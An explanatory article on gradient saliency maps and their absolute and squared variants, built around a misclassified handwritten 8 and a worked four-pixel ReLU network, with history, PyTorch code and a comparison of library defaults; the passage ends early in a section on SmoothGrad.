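# Gradient saliency maps and their squared variant for explaining a misclassified image

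## What a saliency map is and why one is drawn for a wrong answer

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly an image classifier's output depends on each pixel of one image. The map has the same height and width as the image. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it would noticeably alter the classifier's score for a given class, and dark if the change would have almost no effect. Researchers draw these maps mostly for neural networks, whose thousands or millions of weights have no obvious individual meaning. They often draw one when a network misclassifies an image.

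Consider a handwritten 8 whose left side is faint and whose right-hand curves and middle crossing are dark. A person still sees an 8, but a network trained on digits labels it a 3. The faint left side is an obvious possible cause, since a 3 is roughly an 8 without its left half. A speck in the corner or the slant of the writing could also have caused the error. The label alone is not enough to tell which it was, and a saliency map is one way of trying to find out.

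### From pixels to a wrong label

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. In the usual 8-bit convention, 0 is black, 255 is white and the values between are greys (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Digit collections commonly store ink as high numbers and paper as 0, so the digit appears white on black. Programs often divide every number by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. On that scale, a firm stroke of the 8 has values near 1, the empty background is 0, and the faint left side might be 0.1 or 0.2.

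Work in this field often uses two collections of such images, MNIST and USPS. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. USPS has digits scanned from envelopes in the American mail, each 16 by 16 pixels.

For an MNIST image, the network takes in 784 pixel values and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. These class scores, or logits, have no fixed scale and can be negative. S_c is the score of class c, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

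A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all ten so that they add up to 1. Suppose the faint 8 gets a score of 6 for class 3, 5 for class 8, 2 for class 5, 1 for class 9 and 0 for the remaining six. Softmax then gives about 71% to class 3 and 26% to class 8, and the other eight classes share the last 3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

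A person labeled this image 8, so its true class is 8, but the network predicted 3. An image is misclassified when its true and predicted classes differ. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the true class's score, here 6 − 5 = 1, and it is positive whenever the network wrongly ranks the predicted class above the true one. Correcting the answer would require lowering the score for 3, raising the score for 8, or both, until the margin fell below zero.

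### The gradient as a picture

If one pixel on the faint left side goes from 0.10 to 0.11 while the other 783 stay the same, the score for class 3 might drop from 6.000 to 5.996. The ratio of the change in score to the change in the pixel is then −0.004/0.01, or −0.4. As the step shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The derivative's sign shows whether more ink there raises or lowers the score (here it lowers it), and its size shows how strongly the score responds.

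The gradient is the list of all 784 derivatives of one score, taken at one image. Arranging the derivatives by the positions of their pixels gives a gradient map. In practice, a single backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so there is no need to change the pixels one at a time. Most published maps drop the sign and show the magnitude of each derivative or its square.

A pixel's brightness in the map shows how much the class score would respond to a change in that pixel, so bright pixels need not lie on the ink. If the missing left side is why this 8 was misclassified, the map for class 3 should be bright along the faint strokes and on the nearly blank paper beside them, since adding ink there would lower the score for 3.

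The map is also local, meaning it describes the network's behaviour only at this image and for very small changes to it. Another person's 8 has its own gradient, so its map can look quite different.

### Where the method and its names come from

The underlying idea is older than modern image classifiers. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, traces it to perturbation analysis, the study of how a function behaves near a point. In the 1990s researchers applied it to small networks. Some computed derivatives to decide which weights or units they could prune, while others used them to locate the boundaries between classes or to rank a network's inputs by influence. Engelbrecht's survey includes a 1992 study that looked for the measurements that most influenced lost electricity production in a nuclear power plant.

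This literature also used the word "saliency". The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* divides methods for ranking a network's inputs into two approaches. The first looks at how the output or the probability of error changes with an input, and the second looks at the size of the weights leading out of that input. The gradient map developed from the first approach.

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) used the term "saliency map" in a different sense in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. Working with brain scans, they defined the saliency of an input as the rise in the network's training error when that input is removed. Calculating this exactly would have meant retraining the network for each of the 34,863 active points in a scan, which was impractical, so they approximated the rise and ignored the effect of retraining. One of their networks predicted how fast people were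 moving their eyes, and its map highlighted the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same data. But the map summarized the whole training set of 64 scans, so it didn't explain why the network gave a particular output for a particular scan.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) moved to explaining single cases in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They criticized existing methods, including those for neural networks, for taking only an "ensemble view" of which inputs matter. They proposed "explanation vectors", which are gradients of a class probability at the example being explained, and tried them on flower measurements, USPS digits and chemical compounds, with classifiers that were not deep networks. They noted that their notion of explanation depends only on the label the classifier gives, not on whether that label is correct. The procedure therefore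 runs on a misclassified 8 exactly as it would on any other image, and does not indicate that the label is wrong.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to large image classifiers and called the result an "image-specific class saliency map". They start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, with the derivatives as its weights. They noted that Baehrens and others had already applied a similar technique.

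They expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and they tested this in 2013 on the ImageNet challenge, a contest with photographs in 1,000 classes. They used each map to cut out the object and draw a box around it. On 46.4% of test images, none of their five guesses combined the right class with a well-placed box, while the contest's winner failed on 29.9%. Their network had learned only from class labels, not object positions, so this is respectable evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. It is much weaker evidence about why the network chose a label. A map can show where the dog is in a photograph without showing what about the dog led to the label, and the location of a digit centred on blank paper is already obvious.

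The plain method came to be called "vanilla gradient saliency" after more elaborate versions appeared. The Alan Turing Institute's *Gradient Saliency* lists this as an alternative name and treats the method as a baseline for its successors. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, suggests that the plain gradient picture may be too simple to credit to any one researcher, which seems fair given the history.

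The term "saliency map" also has a different meaning in the study of human vision and the parts of computer vision that follow it. There, it refers to a map whose bright patches predict where people will look first in a scene. Researchers check the map against recordings of eye movements. Unlike a gradient map, it needs no classifier or class score.

### Three claims that a map may be taken to support

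Someone might read a gradient map of a misclassified image as showing which pixels the score is sensitive to, which pixels produced the decision, or which features the network relies on in general. What they can learn from it about the error depends on which reading they use. People easily confuse these readings because the same picture seems to illustrate all of them.

The safe way to read a saliency map is as a measure of sensitivity, because that reading follows from the definition of a derivative. If a pixel on the left side of the 8 has a derivative of −0.4 and a pixel in the corner has one of 0.01, the score for 3 responds forty times more strongly to a small change in the left pixel. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned (2015)* describes such heatmaps as marking the pixels that, when changed, would make the image belong more or less to a category.

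A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is a weaker claim than saying that certain pixels produced the decision. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision in a given case, and a gradient map does not meet that definition. For a network that detects cars, they write, the map shows which changes would strengthen or weaken the answer "car", but not the more basic matter of why the network sees a car there at all. Suppose a score is 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 5. The whole score of 5 comes from b, but the derivative is 3 for a and 1 for b, so the map would be brightest on a, which contributed nothing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same objection and adds that the heatmap would not show which pixels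 were pivotal. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) repeats the warning beside a squared map from a network trained on MNIST.

Not everybody accepts this. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) calls the derivative at a single input particularly useful for understanding why the network gave its output there, and Baehrens and colleagues also presented their vectors as answers to a "why" question. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason. If a reason is a share of the score, the example with a and b shows that the gradient doesn't provide one. The gradient is easier to defend when a reason means a change that would have led to a different answer, and people often want this kind of reason for an error, such as why the network answered 3 *rather than* 8. Even so, the gradient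 covers only very small changes. Restoring the left side of the 8 means raising dozens of pixels from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and the derivatives may change over that distance.

Anyone who wants to repair the network most needs to know which features it relies on in general, and a single map supports that claim least. Baehrens and colleagues give a toy example with two input features, in which one class fills a triangle. Both features are equally important over the whole data set, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them, so a gradient taken there would suggest that the other hardly matters.

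Their chemical data give a practical example of this. They trained a classifier on 2,000 of 6,512 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations. A structure called an epoxide generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but for almost all steroids that contained one, the gradient was slightly below zero, consistent with an immunity that chemists had described in 1983. The local gradient was right about these steroids, for which the general rule would have been wrong, but someone who saw only a steroid's gradient would have drawn the wrong conclusion about epoxides in general.

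Many proposed uses of saliency maps rest on this broader claim. The Alan Turing Institute suggests checking whether a pneumonia detector focuses on inflamed lung tissue or on medical equipment in the X-ray, but the same page lists among the method's limitations that it gives only local gradient information, not causal importance. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* proposes averaging the squared derivatives over all the training images to learn what the network has picked up overall, though the average no longer explains the particular image that was misclassified. For the faint 8, a bright left side shows where this network's score for 3 is sensitive on this image. We would need to examine many other 8s to learn whether the network depends on the left side to recognise 8s in general.

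## How the gradient map is computed

In a linear classifier, the score of class c is S_c = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of their weights, and b is the constant bias. Raising pixel i by 0.01 changes the score by 0.01 times w_i regardless of the other pixels, so the weights rank the pixels the same way for every image.

A deep network has no such list, but Simonyan and colleagues obtain one for a single image x₀ from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with the flat one that touches it at a given point:

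S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

The list w is now the gradient of the class score, and b is whatever constant makes the two sides equal at x₀.

### A network with four pixels

An MNIST network has too many weights to follow by hand, so this example uses a network small enough to work out in full, with four input pixels. Pixels a = 1.0 and b = 0.8 lie on strokes that a 3 and an 8 share. Pixels c = 0 (blank) and d = 0.2 (a trace of ink) lie where the left side of an 8 would be.

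Between the pixels and the scores sit three hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of pixels, adds a bias and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b − 1) = ReLU(0.8) = 0.8
- h2 = ReLU(2c + d − 0.1) = ReLU(0.1) = 0.1
- h3 = ReLU(c − a) = ReLU(−1) = 0

The network computes two class scores from these units:

- S_3 = 2·h1 − h2 = 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5
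- S_8 = h1 + 3·h2 + h3 = 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.1

The image shows an 8, but the network predicts 3 by a margin of 0.4. Unit h2 responds to ink on the left, which counts against 3 and in favour of 8, but this image has too little ink there to change the prediction.

### The backward pass

The gradient comes from the chain rule. If a pixel changes a hidden unit at one rate and that unit changes the score at another, the pixel changes the score at the product of the two rates. If the pixel affects the score through several paths, the products for each path are added. Backpropagation applies this rule from the score back to the pixels. At each unit, it stores the derivative of the score with respect to that unit, called the backward signal below.

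In a fully connected layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. In the backward pass, each lower value receives the sum of the signals from the units above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight. For the class 3 map, the signal starts as 1 at S_3 and 0 at S_8. Units h1, h2 and h3 have weights 2, −1 and 0 in S_3, so they receive signals of 2, −1 and 0.

A ReLU lets the signal through unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Units h1 and h2 were active, so their signals of 2 and −1 pass through. Unit h3 was inactive, so it would have blocked any signal. The ReLU has no derivative at an input of exactly zero, and Simonyan and colleagues' rule treats a unit with that input as inactive.

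One more fully connected step leads to the pixels:

- a: 2 × 1 (through h1) + 0 × (−1) (through h3) = 2
- b: 2 × 1 (through h1) = 2
- c: −1 × 2 (through h2) + 0 × 1 (through h3) = −2
- d: −1 × 1 (through h2) = −1

The gradient of S_3 is therefore (2, 2, −2, −1). More ink on the shared strokes would raise the score for 3, and more ink on the left would lower it. Pixel c is blank, but its entry is as large in magnitude as those of the two dark pixels.

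One way to check any entry in the map is to change its pixel slightly and see how the score changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula (f(x + δe_i) − f(x))/δ, where f is the score, δ is a small step and e_i restricts the change to pixel i. If c rises from 0 to 0.01, h2 becomes 0.02 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.12 and S_3 becomes 1.6 − 0.12 = 1.48. The ratio is −0.02/0.01 = −2, which matches the result of the backward pass.

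Image networks usually also contain convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and take a weighted sum at each position. Suppose the image is a single row of pixels and the kernel is (k1, k2, k3). As the kernel moves along the row, a pixel in the middle enters three neighbouring sums, first with weight k3, then k2, then k1. The pixel's backward signal is the total of the backward signals from those three sums, each multiplied by the weight the pixel had in that sum. The weights appear in reverse order, which is why Simonyan and colleagues describe the backward step as a convolution with the flipped kernel.

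A max-pooling layer shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block, often two by two. In the backward pass, that value receives the block's entire gradient and the others receive zero. With two-by-two blocks, this leaves three quarters of the layer's input values with zero gradient, although the earlier convolutions spread the remaining gradient over several pixels.

Some related methods change the ReLU rule. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualization method that Simonyan and colleagues compare with the gradient, blocks a signal when it is negative, regardless of the unit's input. Guided backpropagation, which the medical imaging library MONAI offers alongside the vanilla gradient, blocks a signal if either it or the unit's input is negative. In the four-pixel network, both methods would stop the −1 at h2 and produce (2, 2, 0, 0). The left side of the 8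 would then be missing from the map, even though the score for 3 depends on it. The vanilla gradient keeps the ReLU rule unchanged, so its entries are true derivatives.

### The procedure and its cost

For a trained network and one image, the whole computation runs as follows:

1. Feed the image forward through the network and keep the values of all units.
2. Choose a class c, usually the predicted one, and take its score S_c before softmax.
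3. Set the backward signal to 1 at S_c and to 0 at every other class score.
4. Carry the signal back through the layers by the rules above until it reaches the pixels.
5. Arrange the resulting numbers in the shape of the image.
6. Display them with their signs, as absolute values or as squares.

In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, steps 1 to 5 take a few lines:

```python
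net.eval()
image = image.clone().requires_grad_()    # shape 1 x 1 x 28 x 28
scores = net(image)                       # ten class scores, no softmax
c = scores.argmax()                       # the predicted class
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, c], image)
signed_map = grad[0, 0]                   # 28 x 28 derivatives
```

The first line switches off features that behave randomly during training. The second makes PyTorch track derivatives with respect to the image. *torch.autograd.grad* sums the gradients of all the outputs it is given, so the code passes it only one of the ten class scores.

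Backpropagation computes the map with one forward and one backward pass, because the calculations for all the pixels share the same intermediate results. Changing each pixel value slightly in turn would give nearly the same map, but it takes one forward pass for the original image and one more for each pixel value. That is 785 passes for an MNIST digit and 268,204 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, which has three values per pixel.

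Training also uses backpropagation, but it differentiates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, with respect to the weights while the image stays fixed. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and a class score is differentiated with respect to the pixels. For example, the connection from c to h2 has weight 2, and the backward signal at h2 is −1. The derivative of S_3 with respect to that weight is the signal times the pixel's value, or −1 × 0 = 0. The derivative with respect to the pixel is the signal times the weight, or −1 × 2 = −2. A blank pixel therefore gives its weight a zero gradient when training on this image, but it can still be one of the brightest points in the map.

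### Exact near the image

For a curved function, the Taylor expansion is only an approximation, however small the step. A ReLU network is a special case. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the network reduces to sums and multiplications by fixed weights. In the four-pixel network, with h1 and h2 active, the score for 3 is

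S_3 = 2(a + b − 1) − (2c + d − 0.1) = 2a + 2b − 2c − d − 1.9

The gradient consists of the formula's coefficients. The formula holds for every image with a + b > 1, 2c + d > 0.1 and c < a, so the map is exact for those images.

In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) apply the same reduction to a network with two hidden layers. They replace the weights of inactive units with zeros and multiply out what remains. The result holds for inputs inside a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. The reduction also works with max-pooling, which is linear as long as the largest value in each block stays in the same position. For one handwritten 4 from MNIST, they drew the coefficients for every output of four trained networks and noted that the pictures resemble simple saliency maps.

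*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a ReLU network as linear, up to a constant, on each region with a fixed pattern of active units. This property applies to the class scores. Softmax is curved, so the linear approximation given by a probability's gradient is exact only as the step size approaches zero. The same is true of networks that use smooth units instead of ReLUs.

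How far the exact region extends depends on the image. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance to the nearest switch. For each unit, divide the size of its input z before the ReLU by the length of the gradient of z with respect to the pixels, and take the smallest result. In the four-pixel network:

| Unit | Input z | Gradient of z (a, b, c, d) | Distance to its switch |
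|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.8 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 |
| h2 | 0.1 | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0.1/√5 ≈ 0.045 |
| h3 | −1 | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |

Any change to the image with a length below 0.045 leaves the gradient unchanged. The smallest change that switches h2 would make c negative, which is impossible in a real image. Among possible images, the nearest switch occurs when d falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

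Beyond that distance, whether the linear formula stays exact depends on the direction of the change. If the trace of ink at d is erased, the formula predicts a score of 1.7 for class 3, but the true score stops at 1.6 because h2 switches off halfway. From there on, the gradient is (2, 2, 0, 0). If c is filled in from 0 to 1, no unit switches, and the network's score is −0.5, exactly as the formula predicts. Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the map. If h3 became active, the gradient of S_3 would stay the same, since h3 has no weight in that score.

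A person looking at a map cannot tell which of these cases applies. Real networks also have far more boundaries. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes how flipping the state of one unit leads to a neighbouring region. Many patterns never occur or occur only for unrealistic inputs, but Sattelberg and colleagues report that the regions still typically outnumber the training images. Restoring the left side of a real 8 probably crosses many boundaries, so the gradient at the starting image gives no guarantee about the final score.

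Mucsányi and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from this. They accept that the gradient gives the true rates of change, but they find the comparison oddly artificial, since hardly anyone wants to know why a network's output differs from its output on an almost identical image. The complaint is fair for tiny steps. It has less force where the linear region is wide, as it is for c, but the map alone doesn't show how wide the region is.

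### What current libraries return

Most people who draw these maps call a ready-made function, such as Saliency in Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch. Saliency computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the input and, by default, takes absolute values. For the four-pixel network it would return (2, 2, 2, 1), or (2, 2, −2, −1) with `abs=False`.

Other libraries make different choices. tf-keras-vis and Xplique's *Saliency Maps* serve users of TensorFlow, a rival to PyTorch, and PyHealth is a library for medical data. Their defaults differ in three respects:

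| Library | Output it differentiates | Sign | Colour values of a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | the one the user selects | removed | kept separate |
| MONAI | the highest class score | kept | kept separate |
| tf-keras-vis | the one the user defines | removed | largest kept |
| Xplique | the user's class, at the last layer | removed | largest kept |
| PyHealth | the highest class probability | removed | largest kept |

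The map keeps the largest of the three colour magnitudes, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Xplique's developers recommend using the layer before softmax, but a user who keeps the default on a network that ends in softmax gets the gradient of a probability.

Maps can also differ in how they are scaled. tf-keras-vis normalizes each map by default, so equally bright pixels in two maps can stand for very different derivatives. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a common recipe that adds up the colour magnitudes and cuts off values above the 99th percentile. Without the cutoff, a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of the picture almost black. Input scaling also changes the derivatives. If a program stretches pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 before passing them to the network, the derivative with respect to each stretched value is half the derivative with respect to the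 original value.

Captum's tutorial *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset* illustrates how easily these defaults can mislead someone studying an error. A small network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes labels a plane as a ship, with a probability of about 67%. The code then computes the saliency map for the true class, plane, and displays the gradient magnitudes. The line printed above the pictures gives the prediction as ship, and the map's title does not name a class, so a reader could easily take the map for an explanation of "ship". The map actually shows how strongly the score for "plane" responds to each pixel, but not the direction of the response.

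## Signed, absolute and squared maps

In a signed map, a positive value marks a pixel where slight brightening raises the class score, and a negative value marks one where it lowers the score. For the four-pixel network, the signed map of the score for 3 is (2, 2, −2, −1).

The signs of the derivatives depend on how the program stores the image. If it stored ink as 0 and paper as 1, and the network were adjusted to give the same scores, every derivative would change sign but keep its magnitude.

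*Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) computes signed gradients for a network that marks blood vessels in three-dimensional scans. It interprets positive values as influencing the prediction towards "vessel" and negative values towards "background". This shorthand is useful but can mislead. For example, pixel c has a derivative of −2 but is blank, so it would lower the score for 3 only if someone added ink there.

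The sign of a pixel's derivative can also change from one image to the next. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) shows this with a small filter on a three-by-three grid. The centre cell x₅ enters the score through x₅ − x₅x₂, so its derivative is 1 − x₂. With x₂ = 2 the derivative is −1, but with x₂ = 0.5 it would be +0.5, although both values of x₂ are positive. The paper therefore calculates with signs alone, which leaves the centre cell's sign undetermined and gives a cell a definite sign only when no change in magnitudes could reverse it. In a ReLU network, a pixel's derivative keeps its sign at least until some unit switches on or off.

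### Why most maps drop the sign

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the score. They interpreted the magnitude of a derivative as showing which pixels need the smallest change to affect the score the most. For example, shifting the score for 3 by 0.02 takes a change of 0.01 at a, b or c, and twice that at d. The ranking ignores whether a pixel has to become lighter or darker, because that doesn't affect the size of the change.

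Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added that the sign of a derivative in a photograph can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Suppose a network recognises a ball partly by its contrast with the background. Brightening a white ball on a dark background increases the contrast and raises the score, so the derivatives on the ball are positive. Brightening a dark ball on a light background reduces the contrast and lowers the score, so the derivatives are negative. A signed map would show the two balls in opposite colours, even though both matter to the score in the same way. On ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that absolute values gave clearer maps.

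MNIST digits are always white on black, so more brightness means more ink in every image. Smilkov and colleagues therefore treat a positive gradient in MNIST as a positive signal for the class. Since the sign means the same thing for every digit, a person looking at a faint 8 can use it directly.

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, found little research on the gradient's sign. They suggested that absolute values became the norm because most programmers wrote their saliency code with ImageNet, the standard data set for image networks, in mind. If this explanation is right, anyone who maps a digit with a library's default settings is using a convention suited to photographs.

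Some later methods still rely on magnitudes. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) describes interpreting negative gradients as a remaining challenge. Its method computes gradients for several altered copies of an image and adds up their absolute values, so that negative gradients count as much as positive ones. It gives extra weight to places where the gradient varies between copies.

### What the magnitudes hide

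In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object that taking absolute values makes it impossible to tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. They therefore leave saliency maps out of their comparison of methods.

In the four-pixel network, the ink at a and b supports the answer 3, while c is blank and ink there would have counted against it. The absolute map, (2, 2, 2, 1), hides this difference. It shows all three pixels as equally bright, so a reader could easily think that the network answered 3 because of what was at all three. The difference matters when explaining an error because the strokes at a and b favour the wrong answer, while a stroke at c might have corrected it. The image itself helps only a little, since it shows that c is blank and could only become brighter, but not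 whether that would raise or lower the score for 3.

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports a related problem in Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to combine the channels of a hidden layer into one map. Inserting an absolute value before combining the channels produced maps that showed silhouettes of prominent image features irrelevant to the predicted class. The experiment used hidden layers, so it supports Ancona's objection to pixel maps only by analogy.

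Llorente and colleagues propose drawing two maps instead of one. If g is the derivative for a pixel, the positive map shows ReLU(g), which keeps g where g is above zero, and the negative map shows ReLU(−g), which keeps the size of g where g is below zero. For a colour image, each map takes the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The four-pixel network gives a positive map of (2, 2, 0, 0) and a negative map of (0, 0, 2, 1). The positive map happens to match the result of guided backpropagation for this network, but the negative map preserves the information about the left side.

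A 2023 study compared separate positive and negative maps with the absolute map on two sets of photographs with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The researchers turned pixels black in the order given by a map and tracked how many images kept their original prediction. A smaller area under the resulting curve means predictions changed sooner. For a basic network on CIFAR-10, the area was 0.23 with the absolute map and 0.14 with the positive one. For ConvNeXt, the most accurate network tested, it fell from 0.49 to 0.37 on Imagenette. Turning pixels white in the order given by the negative map produced similar gains, and the separate maps did better for all six combinations of network and data set.

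This result follows partly from the definition of the sign. The absolute map ranks some pixels highly because darkening them *raises* the score, so blackening those pixels is a poor way to change the prediction. But the gradient guarantees this only for tiny changes, and Llorente and colleagues changed pixels to black or white. Their result suggests that the signs often remain useful over much larger steps. It also fits the example of the two balls, since the meaning of a sign can vary between photographs and still be right for the one being explained.

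### The squared map

A squared map replaces each derivative with its square:

R_i = (∂S_c/∂x_i)²

Montavon and colleagues call this formulation common in sensitivity analysis. They point out that the values add up to the squared length of the gradient:

Σ R_i = ‖∇S_c‖²

For the four-pixel network, the squared map is (4, 4, 4, 1). Its values sum to 13, so the gradient has length √13, or about 3.6. This sum has no simple relation to the score, which is 1.5, because the map divides up the score's sensitivity to the pixels rather than the score itself.

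*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* turns the squares into percentages by dividing each by their sum. Pixels a, b and c then each account for about 31% of the sensitivity at this image, and d for about 8%. The paper squares derivatives so that positive and negative values do not cancel when averaged over a data set. That reason doesn't apply to a single grey image, where each pixel has only one derivative.

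Like taking absolute values, squaring has the drawback of removing the sign, since −2 and 2 both become 4. The absolute and squared maps of a grey image rank the pixels in the same order, because a larger magnitude has a larger square. Any test that uses only this order will therefore give the same result for both maps. It may give a different result for the signed map, because the third pixel, c, ranks last in (2, 2, −2, −1) but joint first after squaring, in (4, 4, 4, 1).

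Squaring increases the contrast between pixels. Pixels a, b and c each have 2/7 of the total in the absolute map, and d has 1/7. In the squared map the shares are 4/13 and 1/13, so the ratio rises from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. In a real map, a pixel with a twentieth of the largest derivative would have 5% of full brightness as an absolute value but 0.25% as a square, which is less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Squared maps therefore tend to look cleaner, with a few bright pixels on a black background, but the network's output may still be sensitive to many other pixels that are too dark to see.

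### What absolute values and squares divide up

The choice between absolute values and squares can seem to be only a matter of taste. But each divides up a definite quantity, which follows from the linear approximation near the image. If pixel i has derivative g_i and changes by δ_i, the score changes to first order by

ΔS ≈ Σ g_i δ_i

Suppose first that every pixel may move up or down by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, each pixel with a positive derivative should go up by e, and each pixel with a negative derivative should go down by e. Every term in the sum is then e·|g_i|, so the largest possible change is

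e · Σ |g_i|

The absolute map shows how much each pixel adds to this worst case. In the four-pixel network, the magnitudes sum to 7, so with e = 0.01 the score for 3 can change by at most 0.07. Subtracting 0.01 from a and b and adding 0.01 to c and d lowers the score by the full 0.07, from 1.50 to 1.43. The score cannot rise by that much in a real image, because a already has the highest possible value and c the lowest. Only b and d can move in the direction that raises the score, so the largest possible rise is 0.03.

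For squares, suppose instead that each pixel receives random noise. The noise has a mean of zero and the same variance σ² everywhere, and the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the others. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a term by g_i multiplies its variance by g_i². To first order, the variance of the score is therefore

Var(ΔS) ≈ σ² · Σ g_i²

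The squared map shows how much of this variance comes from each pixel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at every pixel, the variance of the four-pixel network's score is 0.0001 × 13 = 0.0013, so the score typically moves by about 0.036. This calculation leaves out that the noise would sometimes push a above 1 or c below 0.

Squared derivatives also give each pixel's share of the largest rise in the score when we limit the length of the whole change, Σ δ_i² ≤ r², instead of limiting each pixel separately. The score then rises fastest when each pixel changes in proportion to its own derivative, δ_i = r·g_i/‖g‖. Pixel i contributes r·g_i²/‖g‖ to the rise, so its share is g_i² divided by the sum of the squared derivatives.

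Both maps show the effect of changing each pixel separately, but when a pen stroke gets darker, a whole group of pixels changes together. If c and d both rise by 0.01, their effects on the score for 3 add up to −0.03. If b and c change by the same amount, their effects cancel exactly, yet the squared map gives them 8/13 of the total between them. Only the signed map can be used to calculate the response to a stroke, because that response depends on the sum of the signed derivatives along it.

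### Colour images

A colour pixel has three derivatives, which a program has to combine to draw a single map. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude. Llorente and colleagues concede that this may seem arbitrary but note that almost every later paper on saliency maps does the same. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds up the three magnitudes, and Montavon and colleagues suggest that a pixel's three relevance scores can be summed, which for a squared map means adding the squares.

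Here are the results for three pixels with different derivatives:

| Rule | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 0) | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 3 | 6 | 0 | response to an equal rise in all three colours |
| Largest magnitude | 3 | 2 | 3 | response to the single most effective colour |
| Sum of magnitudes | 3 | 6 | 6 | largest response when each colour may move by one unit |
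| Sum of squares | 9 | 12 | 18 | variance under independent noise in each colour |

Squaring never reorders the magnitudes of a grey image, but switching from the usual absolute map to the usual squared map can reorder the pixels of a colour image. This is because the absolute map takes the largest magnitude across the colours, while the squared map adds the squares. A pixel with derivatives (3, 0, 0) ranks above one with (2, 2, 2) by largest magnitude, but below it by summed squares, 9 to 12. Sums of magnitudes and sums of squares can also disagree, because squares favour a pixel whose sensitivity lies mostly in one colour. A pixel with derivatives (1.5, 1.5, 1) ranks above (3, 0, 0) by summed magnitudes, 4 to 3, but below it by summed squares, 5.5 to 9.

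A signed sum can hide a pixel that affects the score. The score responds strongly when the third pixel shifts from green to red, but not at all when its overall brightness changes, so a map of signed sums would give that pixel a value of zero.

*There and Back Again* (2020) considers the same kinds of rule for combining the channels of a hidden layer, which can have hundreds of channels instead of three. It describes the signed sum as a voting mechanism, in which channels with opposite signs can outvote each other. Its own method uses the square root of the summed squares, which ranks locations in the same order as the summed squares.

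Input scaling also affects how the colours combine. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in their paper on the sensitivity analysis package *NeuralSens*, warn that unnormalized inputs can produce misleading results. The pixels in an image of a digit all share one scale, but some programs divide the red, green and blue values of a photograph by slightly different constants before the image reaches the network. This changes the balance between the three derivatives, and squaring them makes any mismatch larger.

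### Squaring before averaging

The choice between signed and squared values has the largest effect when a method averages several maps. Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad for networks whose gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes the signed gradient for each copy and takes the mean.

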